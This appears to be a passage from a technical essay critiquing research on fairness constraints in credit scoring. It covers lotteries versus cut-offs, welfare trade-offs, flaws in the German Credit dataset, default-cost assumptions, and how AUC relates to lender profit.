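Gupta and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that randomised rules can beat deterministic ones. In their rules, the chance of approval rises with the score along an S-shaped curve. This is equivalent to drawing a new cut-off for each applicant at random from a range around a central value.

Gupta and colleagues consider the smallest welfare gap that an egalitarian planner can achieve at each level of profit. Lotteries improve on deterministic rules if and only if the curve of this gap against profit is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points sometimes passes below the curve. They find that this happens when the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses on a default. For a Rawlsian planner, they conclude that lotteries help only if the lender's interests also conflict with those of at least one group.

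The argument starts from a correct observation about a lender that chooses between two rules at random. The lender's expected profit is the weighted average of the two rules' profits, and each group's expected welfare is the weighted average of its welfare under the two rules. The welfare gap is therefore at most the weighted average of the two gaps. The proof goes from this inequality to the conclusion that the randomised front is the hull of the deterministic front, which is the curve formed by joining points on the deterministic front with straight lines wherever that improves on it.

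That step fails because the expected gap from mixing two rules can be much smaller than the average of their separate gaps. Suppose group A is 2 units ahead under one rule and group B is 2 units ahead under another. If a lender chooses between the rules by tossing a coin, the expected gap is zero, but every point on the line joining the two rules has a gap of 2.

The two-group example, with a default loss of 50, has such a pair. Approving the top level in both groups puts A ahead by 2.925, and approving only B's top level puts B ahead by 3.195. If the lender uses the first rule 52% of the time and the second otherwise, the gap closes and profit is 2.15 per applicant. In practice, it would approve all of group B's top-level applicants and a randomly chosen 52% of group A's. Choosing one rule at random for everyone, with the same odds, would give the same expected values but would always leave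 one group about 3 units behind.

| Rule (A, B) | Profit | Welfare gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top, top | 3.15 | 2.925 |
| **52% of top, top** | **2.15** | **0** |
| Top, top two | 1.55 | 0.445 |
| None, none | 0 | 0.135 |
| Top, all | −2.35 | 0.025 |

The four deterministic rules in the table make up the egalitarian front and lie on a convex curve. At a profit of 2.15, the lottery reduces the gap to zero and beats three of the four rules on both measures. It uses a rule, (none, top), that is not on the deterministic front. Under the hull argument, lotteries could only fill in the spaces between the four rules, so the argument wrongly puts the smallest gap at that profit at about 1.37.

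The mistake therefore understates what lotteries can do. Lotteries still help whenever the front has the wrong curvature, but they can also help with other curvatures.

The conditions on the lender's stakes are even less well supported, because the proofs describe how the curve should bend but don't derive it. Under these conditions, the deterministic and randomised fronts should coincide when the gain and the loss are both 10. But in the two-group example, a randomised rule that approves 93% of A's top level and the top two levels of B closes the gap and earns a profit of 4.65. The deterministic rule with the smallest gap, (top, all), earns 4.55 and leaves a gap of 0.025.

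Gupta and colleagues' measure of conflicting interests is also doubtful. They multiply the lender's value by the borrower's value for each of the four outcomes, add the products, and interpret a positive total as aligned interests. For the lender that gains 10 and loses 50, the total is 10 × 10 + (−50) × (−5) = 350, yet this lender's interests conflict with those of every borrower whose repayment probability is between 0.3125 and 0.833.

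### How the two results fit together

The papers differ partly because Gupta and colleagues compare lotteries only with ordinary cut-offs, while Wilms and Heitz also allow reversed ones. This matters most when a lender gains much more than it loses. In that case, Gupta and colleagues predict a benefit from lotteries, and Wilms and Heitz allow for reversed cut-offs.

The lender that gains 10 and loses 1 approves everyone in B, and it can lower A's welfare to B's level, 5.275, in three ways.

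| Treatment of group A | Profit per applicant |
|---|---:|
| Refuse the safest first (reversed cut-off) | 6.34 |
| Give everyone a 75% chance | 6.28 |
| Refuse the riskiest first (ordinary cut-off) | 6.09 |

The lottery beats the ordinary cut-off, as Gupta and colleagues would expect, and the reversed cut-off beats the lottery, as the theorem implies. Their calculations for the German data fall into this case because they set the lender's loss on a default at 1% of the loan, which makes the lender more lenient than the borrower whenever a loan earns more than about 2.2% in interest over its term.

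A lottery might still be the better choice, because it costs the lender little more than the reversed cut-off does here and does not single out the most reliable applicants for refusal.

Ties in repayment probability are another source of disagreement. Lotteries are unnecessary in the theorem because it assumes that repayment probabilities are continuous, so a lender can always move a cut-off slightly. In the two-group example, 60% of group A share a probability of 0.95, so no cut-off can separate them. If their probabilities differed a little, the lender could replace the 52% lottery with a higher cut-off for group A.

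Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, proved a version of the result that allows for ties. A bank that maximizes profit while keeping average welfare equal in two groups needs a lottery only for applicants exactly at the margin. Their version also lets profit and welfare vary from loan to loan. The bank then ranks applicants by a combination of the two, so a single cut-off on repayment probability may no longer be enough.

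The theorem covers only lenders that may use a different rule for each group, which the law may forbid. Under a shared rule, a lender cannot make an exchange in one group without making it in the other, so the proof does not apply. Lotteries may then help even when scores are continuous. In the two-group example, giving every top-level applicant a 50% chance earns 1.58 and leaves a gap of 1.395, while approving everyone in the top two levels earns 0.35 and leaves a gap of 2.305. A higher shared cut-off might do as well as the lottery, depending on how each group's scores are distributed within the top level.

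### Equality by levelling down

When a default costs 50, the 52% lottery is the most profitable way to close the welfare gap, but it benefits no applicant. Compared with approving the top level in both groups, it lowers the lender's profit from 3.15 to 2.15 and group A's average welfare from 5.30 to 2.375, while group B's stays at 2.375. An egalitarian planner who looks only at the gap would consider this an improvement, while a Rawlsian planner would consider the profit wasted because the worse-off group gains nothing.

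Ben-Porat and colleagues showed that the worse-off group cannot lose when a bank has to equalize welfare between two groups and does so in the most profitable way. The common level lies between the two groups' previous levels. This is because the highest possible profit from each group rises with welfare up to the level the bank would choose freely, and falls after that. If the common level were below both previous levels, the bank could earn more by raising it, and if it were above both, the bank could earn more by lowering it. A profit-maximizing bank would therefore not respond by refusing everybody, if lending was profitable to begin with.

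The common welfare level depends on the cost of default. When a default costs the bank 50, raising group B's welfare by one unit requires lending to borrowers at its middle level, which costs the bank 1.29. Each unit of welfare restored to group A earns back only 0.69, so the bank leaves B's welfare unchanged and lowers A's to match it.

If a default costs 30, raising group B by one unit costs the bank 0.32, and restoring one unit to group A earns it 0.78. The bank therefore approves the top two levels in B and 93% of the top level in A. Both groups end at 4.855, up from 2.375 for B and down from 5.30 for A. The equality requirement helps group B only if a default costs less than about 39, which at 10% interest means the bank recovers more than about 61% of a bad loan. If the bank recovers less, the requirement only hurts group A.

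### What a fairness constraint implies about welfare

The analysis so far assumes that the planner knows what a loan is worth to borrowers. Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider a regulator who misjudges this value. In their example, the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. A loan is worth the same to every borrower, but the regulator imposes equality of opportunity, which counts only loans to people who would repay.

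One group has a few perfectly safe applicants, and nobody else in it would repay. The bank lends to a third of this group, including everyone who would repay. It lends to two thirds of the other group but misses one in seven of its repayers. The regulator compares the shares of repayers who get loans and concludes that the second group is disadvantaged, even though its applicants are twice as likely to get a loan. Finding more repayers in the second group would be expensive, so the bank equalizes the shares by refusing one in seven of the safe applicants in the first. The share of the first group with a loan falls from 33% to 29%, although this group was already worse off.

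Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the regulator correctly identifies the worse-off group. The bank then keeps every loan it was already making to that group and may add more. The regulator can identify the worse-off group without exact values. If each assumed value is within a factor of 1.5 of the true one, the identification is correct whenever one group's measured welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's.

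However, the proof assumes that a loan does not harm the average recipient. The paper describes this assumption as easy to relax, but more loans to people below their own break-even probability would make the group worse off. A regulator would need to know something about the effects of default, as well as which group is behind.

The harm to both groups that Hu and Chen found has a different cause. They studied a classifier that draws a straight boundary between approvals and refusals, and limited the association between group membership and an applicant's distance from that boundary. Researchers often use this limit as a stand-in for parity because it is easier to compute. Hu and Chen gradually tightened the limit and recorded the share of each group that was approved, which they treated as the group's welfare.

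Small changes to the limit often moved the boundary without altering any decision, so the classifier fitted the data less well and no applicant was better off. At some points, the next applicant to cross the boundary lost an approval and nobody gained one. On US census income data, some stricter limits left both groups with fewer approvals than looser ones did. But approvals rose and fell irregularly as the limit changed, so looser limits were not always better.

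These findings are compatible with the guarantee for the worse-off group because the two settings differ. The bank in *Protecting the Protected Group* can use a separate rule for each group and must equalize welfare directly, while the classifier here uses one boundary for everybody and limits a statistical proxy for parity. The harm in this case is evidence against choosing the rule with the smallest measured disparity, but weaker evidence about constraints written directly in terms of welfare.

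Another way to understand a constraint is to work out how much weight a planner would have to put on each person's welfare to make the same decisions without it. Hu and Chen proved that any set of approvals is optimal under some set of weights. Their construction gives more weight to people who gain less from approval. For yes-or-no decisions, these weights make every approval equally valuable, so the planner would be just as satisfied giving the same number of loans to other people. The weights are therefore consistent with the lender's decisions but don't explain why it approved these applicants rather than others.

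Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) obtain more informative weights by including profit. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data: Score-Based Classifiers for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning*, they give each applicant a profit score and a welfare score, and approve those for whom a weighted sum of the two is positive. As the weight on welfare increases, these rules trace the Pareto front between profit and total welfare.

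They then reverse the calculation for a lender that must keep the groups' approval rates within a set distance of each other. Suppose the lender responds by accepting an expected loss of up to 30 euros per loan in one group and requiring an expected profit of at least 20 euros per loan in the other. It is acting as though a loan were worth 30 euros to society in the first group and cost society 20 euros in the second. Rolf and colleagues proved that these implied welfare scores are never negative for the group whose cut-off falls and never positive for the group whose cut-off rises. A stricter limit corresponds to a higher weight on the scores.

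They demonstrated this with credit-score data from the textbook by Barocas and colleagues. In this example, the implied value of a loan depends on the applicant's race and likelihood of repayment, and each permitted difference in approval rates corresponds to a particular weight on welfare.

The 52% lottery also implies welfare weights. At the margin, the lender gives up 7 in profit to withhold 10.2 units of welfare from a top-level applicant in group A. It is acting as though each unit of A's welfare had a weight of −0.69 and, since the groups are the same size, each unit of B's had a weight of 0.69. B gains nothing because lending to its middle level would give up 1.29 in profit per unit of welfare, which a weight of 0.69 doesn't justify. Only a planner who objects to the gap itself would give A's welfare a negative weight.

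## Benchmark test: accuracy-optimal rules scored by profit and borrower welfare

In the two-group example, the predictive and Rawlsian fronts had no rule in common when a default cost the lender 50. Those groups were invented, so the result may not hold for real loans. Gupta and colleagues tested whether it does on German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank loans that is one of the most widely used data sets in algorithmic fairness research.

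### A thousand loans from the 1970s

A regional bank in southern Germany made these loans between 1973 and 1975. Each record covers the borrower's finances and personal situation, the amount and length of the loan, and whether the borrower kept to the contract. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 did.

The records cover only loans the bank had approved, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, though Gupta and colleagues describe them as applications. The test is easier to run because the outcome of each loan is known, but the data leave out the people the bank turned away, who were probably riskier than those it accepted.

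The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, also describes bad loans as heavily oversampled compared with the bank's actual business. A score fitted to this sample therefore underestimates applicants' chances of repaying. If only 5% of the bank's loans went bad, an applicant given a 50% chance of repaying by the score would actually have had about an 89% chance. A cut-off that looks right for the sample could therefore be far too strict for the bank.

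The loan amounts were also transformed in an unknown way that kept only their order, so a profit in Deutsche Mark computed from these data does not correspond to money that the bank earned.

For a study of fairness, the worst problem is the variable for sex. Under the usual coding, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports that 109 of 310 women (35%) and 191 of 690 men (28%) defaulted. But the bank gave single men the same code as women who were or had been married. The original documentation listed that code as female, so the "women" include an unknown number of single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls experiments that extract sex from these data "noisy at best".

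Gupta and colleagues used the original coding, so their results are not evidence about how lending rules treat women and men. The error doesn't invalidate their comparison of the fronts, which needs only two groups with different repayment rates.

### Where the accuracy-optimal rules land

Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 124 units, to estimate each person's probability of repaying. They then froze the network and tried 100 cut-offs, evenly spaced from 1% to 99%. Each group has its own cut-off, so there are 10,000 possible pairs. For randomised rules, they also tried ten settings for how sharply the chance of approval rises with the score.

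When scored by profit and borrower welfare, the rules on the predictive front covered a small part of the utility space, and many were inefficient. Optimizing directly for profit and welfare produced better compromises between the two, and a much wider choice of them.

Gupta and colleagues make this comparison in a single figure, for one data set, and give no summary number. The figure supports the claim that the fronts can differ on real records, but it does not show how much profit a bank would typically give up by choosing its rule by accuracy and equality of opportunity, or how much welfare its borrowers would lose.

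The two percentages that Gupta and colleagues give when discussing the figure describe the trade-off between profit and fairness within utility space. With group-specific rules, the lender could satisfy a Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but closing the egalitarian gap completely left it with less than 75%. Shared rules could not bring the gap near zero without a substantial loss.

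The Rawlsian figure is less surprising given that Gupta and colleagues set the lender's loss on a default at only 1% of the loan. Suppose the same 700 repayers and 300 defaulters each apply for a one-year loan of 1,000 euros at 10% interest. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the repayers and earn 70 euros per applicant. A lender that approved everybody, without using a model, would earn 67 euros per applicant, or 96% as much. With losses this small, the lender has little reason to refuse anyone, and the worst-off group also does fairly well when everyone gets a loan.

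The egalitarian planner would still object to approving everyone. With the borrower values used so far, average welfare would be 5.85 for men and 4.73 for women, because more of the women default. Refusing 17% of the men by lottery would remove this gap. If all the loans were alike, the lender would then earn about 84% of the profit it could earn with perfect foresight. Equal welfare therefore doesn't have to reduce profit by the more than 25% that Gupta and colleagues report. Their larger loss presumably reflects the scores, the sizes of the loans and the kinds of rules they searched. Even their flattest curve could not represent this lottery, because that curve gives every applicant between a 38% and a 62% chance of approval.

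### Measuring a whole front

Most of the experiments compare randomised rules with deterministic ones. Gupta and colleagues make this comparison with hypervolume, a standard way to reduce a Pareto front to one number. In two dimensions, hypervolume is the area covered by outcomes that are better than a reference point but no better than some rule on the front. The reference point is chosen to be slightly worse than anything on the front.

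Suppose a front has two rules and the reference point is zero on both axes. The first rule has a profit of 10 and a welfare score of 2, and the second has a profit of 6 and a score of 5. The first covers a rectangle with an area of 10 × 2 = 20. The second adds 6 × 3 = 18 above it, for a hypervolume of 38. An ideal rule with a profit of 10 and a score of 5 would cover 50, so the normalised hypervolume is 38/50, or 0.76.

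A larger hypervolume means that the lender and the planner have better compromises to choose from, but the rule they choose may not be better, because the area includes parts of the front that neither would accept. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, so values from different data sets are hard to compare.

Two of the other data sets in the experiments concern credit, and the remaining two concern hiring and the treatment of sepsis. One of the credit data sets is synthetic. Formulas generate each applicant's gender, age, education, income, savings and loan, which determine the probability of repayment, so Gupta and colleagues could use the true probabilities instead of estimates. The other, Home Credit, comes from a public data science competition and has 98,859 applicants after incomplete records were removed. With an egalitarian planner, the normalised hypervolumes on the training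 data were as follows.

| Data | Shared, deterministic | Shared, randomised | Group-specific, deterministic | Group-specific, randomised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| German Credit | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Home Credit | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Randomisation helps most when the lender must use one rule for everybody. Allowing a separate cut-off for each group helps much more than randomisation. On the Home Credit data, separate cut-offs raise the value from 0.02 to 0.97 without any lottery, and adding lotteries raises it by another 0.01.

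With a Rawlsian planner, randomisation made almost no difference on any of the three datasets. On Home Credit, even the shared deterministic rules scored 0.99, so profit and the welfare of the worst-off group hardly conflicted.

None of these numbers measures how much profit and borrower welfare are lost by choosing rules by accuracy. Comparing the hypervolume of the projected front with that of the direct front could have measured this, but Gupta and colleagues report hypervolume only for rules they selected by profit and welfare.

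### What a default is assumed to cost

Gupta and colleagues write that they took both the lender's and the borrowers' values for German Credit from Hertweck and colleagues, but only the borrower values match. Hertweck and colleagues assumed that the bank loses the entire loan when a borrower defaults, while Gupta and colleagues assumed that it loses 1%.

A third set of values is the 5-to-1 cost table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version of the data that most researchers use.

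*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the paper by Gupta and colleagues, also estimates the bank's average loss given default on the German data, at 1,221 marks for women and 1,164 for men. It puts the expected interest at 312 marks for women and 496 for men. A 1% loss would reach 1,200 marks only on a loan of 120,000 marks, which was very large for a consumer loan at the time.

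The table below converts each set of values into a break-even probability. It uses the averages in marks as a rough approximation of the stakes of a typical loan. The two formulas from Gupta and colleagues that depend on the terms of the loan use assumed terms of 10% annual interest over one year for German Credit and fifteen years for Home Credit.

| Source of the lender's values | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Break-even probability |
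|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hertweck and colleagues, German Credit | 10% of loan | 100% of loan | 0.909 |
| Cost table supplied with German Credit | 1 | 5 | 0.833 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, German Credit, women | 312 marks | 1,221 marks | 0.80 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, German Credit, men | 496 marks | 1,164 marks | 0.70 |
| *Accuracy* | *1* | *1* | *0.5* |
| Gupta and colleagues, German Credit | 10% of loan | 1% of loan | 0.091 |
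| Gupta and colleagues, synthetic credit | 28.55 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| Gupta and colleagues, Home Credit | 93% of loan | 0.1% of loan | 0.001 |

(In the cost table, the gain is the cost that the bank avoids by accepting a good customer. Gupta and colleagues print some of their default values with a minus sign and some without, but they define profit as interest minus the loss on default, so the table treats all of them as losses.)

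The synthetic values are strange even as an illustration. Gupta and colleagues define the loss of 0.44 as a tenth of the average loan, so the average loan is about 4.4 units, and a repaid loan brings in more than six times what the bank lent. For Home Credit, they count fifteen years of monthly payments as income, subtract the loan, and set the loss on default at a thousandth of the loan. Majumdar and colleagues' figures for the same data imply a break-even probability of roughly 0.58 for men and 0.67 for women.

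### Too lenient or too strict

Gupta and colleagues' lender values for credit all put the most profitable cut-off below 0.5, the cut-off that maximises accuracy, while all the other lender values put it above 0.5. Accuracy and profit differ for the same reason in both cases, but the practical implications are opposite. Here are three applicants for a one-year loan of 1,000 euros at 10% interest, with the bank's expected profit in brackets.

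| Chance of repaying | Most accurate decision | Bank that loses the whole loan | Bank that loses 1% | Better for the applicant |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Approve | Refuse (−230) | Approve (+67) | Approve |
| 40% | Refuse | Refuse (−560) | Approve (+34) | Approve |
| 20% | Refuse | Refuse (−780) | Approve (+12) | Refuse |

If the bank loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, a rule chosen for accuracy approves too many loans to maximize profit. To correct this, the bank would have to refuse people like the first applicant, who would benefit from a loan.

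A bank that loses only 1% would find the accurate rule too strict. It would also want to lend to the second applicant, who would gain from the loan, and to the third, whom the loan would harm on average. A regulator would have to worry about a bank that lends to people who cannot afford the debt.

A bank cannot tell which way to move its cut-off just from knowing that accuracy-optimal rules are inefficient for profit and welfare. It also needs to know what a default costs. The projected front of Gupta and colleagues applies to an unusually lenient lender. With the cost table supplied with the data, accuracy-optimal rules would probably err in the opposite direction.

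Which policy is better for the 1,000 applicants depends heavily on the costs. Approving everybody is right 70% of the time, and refusing everybody is right 30% of the time. Under the supplied cost table, however, approving everybody costs 1.5 per applicant, while refusing everybody costs 0.7, less than half as much. If a default costs 1% of the loan, approving everybody is again the better policy and close to the best possible one.

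The bank also partly determines the costs, because it sets the size and length of each loan. Majumdar and colleagues used a causal model to estimate what would have happened if the bank had offered the men in the German data the smaller, shorter loans it offered women. About 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and 1% of those who repaid would have defaulted. For men, the bank's average loss given default would have fallen from 1,164 to 940 marks, and its expected interest from 496 to 394 marks.

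These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the loan terms and the outcome, and they depend on the sex variable, which is unreliable. If they are roughly right, a smaller loan might suit some applicants near the cut-off better than approval or refusal of the loan they asked for. Neither the predictive front nor the front in utility space includes that option.

### A front that mostly loses money

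Hertweck and colleagues had already plotted a front for the German data with their much harsher assumption about defaults. They fitted a logistic regression, a simpler model than a neural network, and tried 101 ordinary and 101 reversed cut-offs for each group, which gave 40,804 pairs of rules. For each pair they computed the bank's average profit per customer and the average welfare of repayers in the group where repayers did worse. They left defaulters out of the welfare average because, in their scenario, stakeholders had agreed that only people who repay have a claim to benefit.

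The front had 35 points. At the most profitable point, women who would repay were worse off than men who would repay. At the other end, every repayer got a loan, and average welfare among repayers reached its maximum of 10 for both women and men. From the most profitable point to the other end, the worse-off group's welfare rose steadily, while the gap between the groups shrank unevenly.

Most points on this front would lose the bank money. If the bank approved everyone in the data, it would earn 10% on the 70% of loans that are repaid and lose everything on the other 30%, an average loss of 23% of the amount lent. A bank would have to accept many of these defaulters to be sure of reaching every repayer.

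Hertweck and colleagues set the loss-making rules aside because a bank that followed them would eventually go out of business. They suggest that stakeholders might favour a few of the profitable rules, near the high-profit end of the front. These rules gave repayers in both groups high welfare, and a slightly more profitable rule would have greatly reduced the welfare of the worse-off repayers.

This plot is a useful check on the 98% that a Rawlsian planner leaves the lender in the later paper. Both studies use the same loans and borrower values and look at the worse-off group. In the later paper, the lender can satisfy the planner at almost no cost, whereas in this plot most of the efficient rules would bankrupt it. The models differ, and so do the people whose welfare counts, but the most obvious explanation is the cost of a default. A real bank usually loses between 1% and 100% of a defaulted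 loan, so neither result should be read as an estimate of what fairness would cost it.

The plot by Hertweck and colleagues supports the claim that profit and borrower welfare can conflict sharply. It doesn't add a second measurement of the distance between the projected and direct fronts, because they did not compare their front with rules chosen for accuracy.

### Do the constants matter?

Gupta and colleagues write that their values are illustrations, not recommendations. The theory requires only that utilities are weighted sums of the four outcomes and that the planner's objective has a known curvature. In their view, the trade-offs depend on how the lender's gain compares with its loss and whether its interests are aligned with the borrowers'. The exact values affect only how large the improvements are.

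They support this with two tests. On the German data, they assumed that women benefit more than men from a loan that is approved and repaid. Randomised rules still scored higher, with a normalised hypervolume of 0.52 against 0.47 for shared rules and 0.97 against 0.92 for group-specific ones.

The test on synthetic credit data varied the ratio of the lender's gain to its loss, once with borrower values that the paper classifies as aligned with the lender's and once with values it classifies as misaligned. Under the egalitarian standard, the advantage of randomised rules grew as the gain became larger relative to the loss, and alignment made almost no difference. Under the Rawlsian standard, randomisation helped noticeably only when interests were misaligned and the gain was much larger than the loss. When the gain was no larger than the loss, randomisation brought no visible improvement under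 either standard.

The tests do show that the pattern survives some changes in the values. But the ratio of gain to loss is itself a result of the constants, so the distinction between structure and constants gives little protection here. Replacing a loss of 1% with a loss of 100% changes the structure. It takes the lender from a gain ten times its loss to a loss ten times its gain, and into the range where the synthetic test found no benefit from lotteries. The supplied cost table and the estimates of Majumdar and colleagues fall into that range as well. (Lotteries can still help such a lender, as the two-group example showed, but the rules there were different.)

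Both tests also compare randomised rules with deterministic ones. Neither repeats the comparison between rules chosen for accuracy and rules chosen for profit and welfare, so the robustness of that comparison's result is untested, though the theory gives some reason to expect it to hold broadly.

### From the training data to new applicants

The network classified 98% of the people in its training data correctly, but only 72% of those in the unseen test data. A gap this large suggests overfitting, meaning that the network had largely memorised its training examples. If the test data had the same share of good loans as the full set, approving everyone would be correct about 70% of the time, so the network's yes-or-no decisions were barely more accurate than using no model.

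Overfitting can distort the comparison of fronts by making the conflict look smaller on the training data than it is. A network that classifies 98% of people correctly usually gives most of them scores close to 0 or 1. Few people then score between cut-offs of 0.09 and 0.5, so moving the cut-off from one to the other changes few decisions.

On new applicants, the scores probably stay extreme but are wrong much more often, so a cut-off derived from the lender's break-even probability would no longer reliably separate loans expected to make money from those expected to lose it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes reasonably calibrated scores. They report accuracy for this network but no measure of calibration.

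Gupta and colleagues took the rules that were efficient for profit and welfare on the training data, scored them on the test data, and kept the best results as a new front. They conclude that the overall pattern largely held, with randomised rules matching or beating deterministic ones, although some fronts became narrower.

The unnormalised hypervolumes allow a closer look. The table gives the increase in area from adding randomised rules, with an egalitarian planner.

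| Data | Rules | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic credit | Shared | +83% | +83% |
| Synthetic credit | Group-specific | +6% | +8% |
| German Credit | Shared | +94% | +5% |
| German Credit | Group-specific | +12% | +51% |
| Home Credit | Shared | 21 times as large | 25 times as large |
| Home Credit | Group-specific | +1% | +4% |

On the synthetic data, where the scores are the true probabilities, the improvements are nearly identical on both halves. They are also fairly stable on Home Credit, where the network had many more examples and was 93% accurate in training and 92% in testing. They are unstable on the German data, where an apparent doubling of the area for shared rules almost disappears in testing, while the improvement for group-specific rules quadruples. Under the Rawlsian standard, the group-specific deterministic rules even did slightly better than the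 randomised ones on the German test data.

German Credit is thus the least reliable of the three datasets, and it is the only one for which Gupta and colleagues show the projected front. Home Credit would be much better for measuring the gap, because it has almost a hundred times as many applicants and its model performs about as well on unseen applicants as on those it was trained on. Repeating the projection on Home Credit, with loss given default varying from a few per cent to the whole loan, would show how large the gap is and where it changes direction.

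## Benchmark studies of whether better prediction brings lenders more profit

The German test judged rules by their accuracy, but lenders more often compare models by how well they rank applicants, using a measure called AUC. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared AUC with profit on seven credit data sets in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* and found a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures always put the models in the same order. A model that ranks applicants better therefore usually earns more, but there are exceptions, some of them large.

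### What AUC measures

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(repayer scores higher) + ½ · P(scores are equal)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5. Banks also report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and so ranks models in the same order. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains that banks and regulators care about how customers are ranked because a customer's rank determines their rating class, which determines their interest rate and fees.

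AUC depends only on how a model ranks applicants, so it would stay the same if the model halved every applicant's probability of repaying. A bank that lends only when that probability is above its break-even value would then refuse everyone.

AUC can favour the less profitable model even when the predicted probabilities are good. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example in which two models rank the same ten applicants, five of whom would repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B 0.72. The table adds profits for one-year loans of 1,000 euros at 10% interest, with 30% of the loan lost on default.

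| Loans the bank can fund | Model A (AUC 0.80) | Model B (AUC 0.72) |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 2 repay, 1 defaults: −100 euros | 3 repay: +300 euros |
| 5 | 4 repay, 1 defaults: +100 euros | 3 repay, 2 default: −300 euros |

Model B is better at picking the three safest applicants. Model A makes a mistake near the top of the list and offsets it with a better ranking further down, but that doesn't help a bank that can fund only three loans.

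### Averaging over funding levels

*The Financing of Debt Relief* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) calculates the monetary value of AUC to a firm with a limited budget. It studies US mortgage servicers, which collect mortgage payments on behalf of investors. Servicers can buy loans with missed payments out of an investment pool, but must pay the full outstanding balance in cash, so they may not be able to afford every loan they want to buy.

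Suppose a firm can fund a share m of its cases, a share p of all cases would succeed if funded, and each success is worth R. Let Γ(m) be the share of all successes that the score places in the top m. Compared with choosing cases at random, the score is worth

R · p · (Γ(m) − m)

The average of this over every m from 0 to 1 is

R · p · (1 − p) · (AUC − ½)

AUC therefore measures a score's value to a firm that is equally likely to have any level of funding. The formula also assumes that even the lowest-scoring cases are worth funding. A consumer lender would reject its riskiest applicants if it expected to lose money on them, but AUC still depends partly on how well a model ranks them.

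Bandyopadhyay compares two calibrated scores for a population in which half the cases would succeed. The narrow score gives 20% of cases a success probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.375. The broad score gives half the cases a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The broad score has the higher AUC, 0.80 compared with 0.70.

At a funding level of 7.2%, however, the narrow score is worth two thirds more than the broad one. Servicers without bank deposits bought that share of eligible loans in June 2020, when the pandemic had left them short of cash. Bank servicers bought 86.2%, and at that level the broad score is worth 2.4 times as much as the narrow one. The two scores are worth the same at a funding level of about 29%.

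This result is theoretical, and the paper's 1.9 million mortgage records do not test it, because they show which loans the servicers bought, while the scores in the theory predict which borrowers would recover. But the arithmetic applies to any firm that must ration its funds, and a lender can check it by comparing models at the number of loans it expects to make.

### Expected maximum profit

AUC also leaves out the cost of a default. Verbraken and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with a measure called expected maximum profit (EMP), which compares screening applicants with approving them all. When a bank refuses a defaulter, it avoids losing a share b of the loan. When it refuses a repayer, it gives up a return r. If π_D and π_R are the shares of defaulters and repayers among applicants, and F_D(t) and F_R(t) are the shares of each group with scores below a cut-off t, then

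EMP = ∫ max_t [ b · π_D · F_D(t) − r · π_R · F_R(t) ] f(b) db

For each possible loss b, the formula finds the most profitable cut-off. It then averages the results, weighting each by f(b), which describes how likely that loss is.

Suppose 30% of applicants would default, repaid loans return 26.64%, and a cut-off screens out half the defaulters and a tenth of the repayers. If a default loses the whole loan, screening avoids 15 cents of losses per euro requested and gives up 1.9 cents of returns, for a gain of about 13 cents. If a default loses 27.5% of the loan, the gain is only about 2 cents.

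Both of those percentages come from values that Kozodoi and colleagues adopted from Verbraken and colleagues. Under these assumptions, 55% of defaults cost the lender nothing in the end, 10% lose the whole loan, and losses on the rest are spread evenly in between. The average loss is then 27.5% of the loan, almost the same as the return on a repaid loan, so a lender facing the average loss breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.51. The cut-off that maximises accuracy is therefore close to the one that maximises profit.

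Kozodoi and colleagues then changed the formula to make refusing everyone the baseline:

profit = r · π_R · (share of repayers approved − share refused) − b · π_D · (share of defaulters approved)

The profit formula counts the return on a loan twice, as income when the bank approves someone who repays and as a loss when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Refusing everyone should yield zero profit, but under this formula it yields a loss. The double counting also lowers the break-even probability of repayment from 0.51 to 0.34.

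The correlation of 0.80 therefore applies to a lender that loses fairly little when a borrower defaults. If the lender lost the whole loan on every default, the same return would require a repayment probability of at least 0.79, and profit would depend on how well the model ranked the safest applicants. The correlation with AUC could well be weaker for such a lender.

### Eight fairness methods on seven data sets

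The seven data sets range from the 1,000 German loans to 307,511 Home Credit applications, and their default rates range from 4% to 33%. Kozodoi and colleagues compared applicants under 25 with older ones, which avoids the faulty sex variable in the German data. They measured unfairness by averaging the gap in approval rates between young and old repayers with the same gap for defaulters.

The study tested eight methods for making a model fairer. Some change the training data, some add a fairness term to the training objective, and some adjust the finished scores or decisions. The table shows the average change from a model with no fairness method.

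| Method | What it changes | AUC | Profit | Fairness |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prejudice remover | Training | +0.4% | −4.3% | +9% |
| Meta-fair algorithm | Training | −3.0% | −7.3% | −21% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | +0.8% | −10.6% | +5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −0.2% | −13.9% | +3% |
| Reweighing | Data | −3.2% | −23.0% | +61% |
| Platt scaling by group | Scores | −0.5% | −27.0% | −108% |
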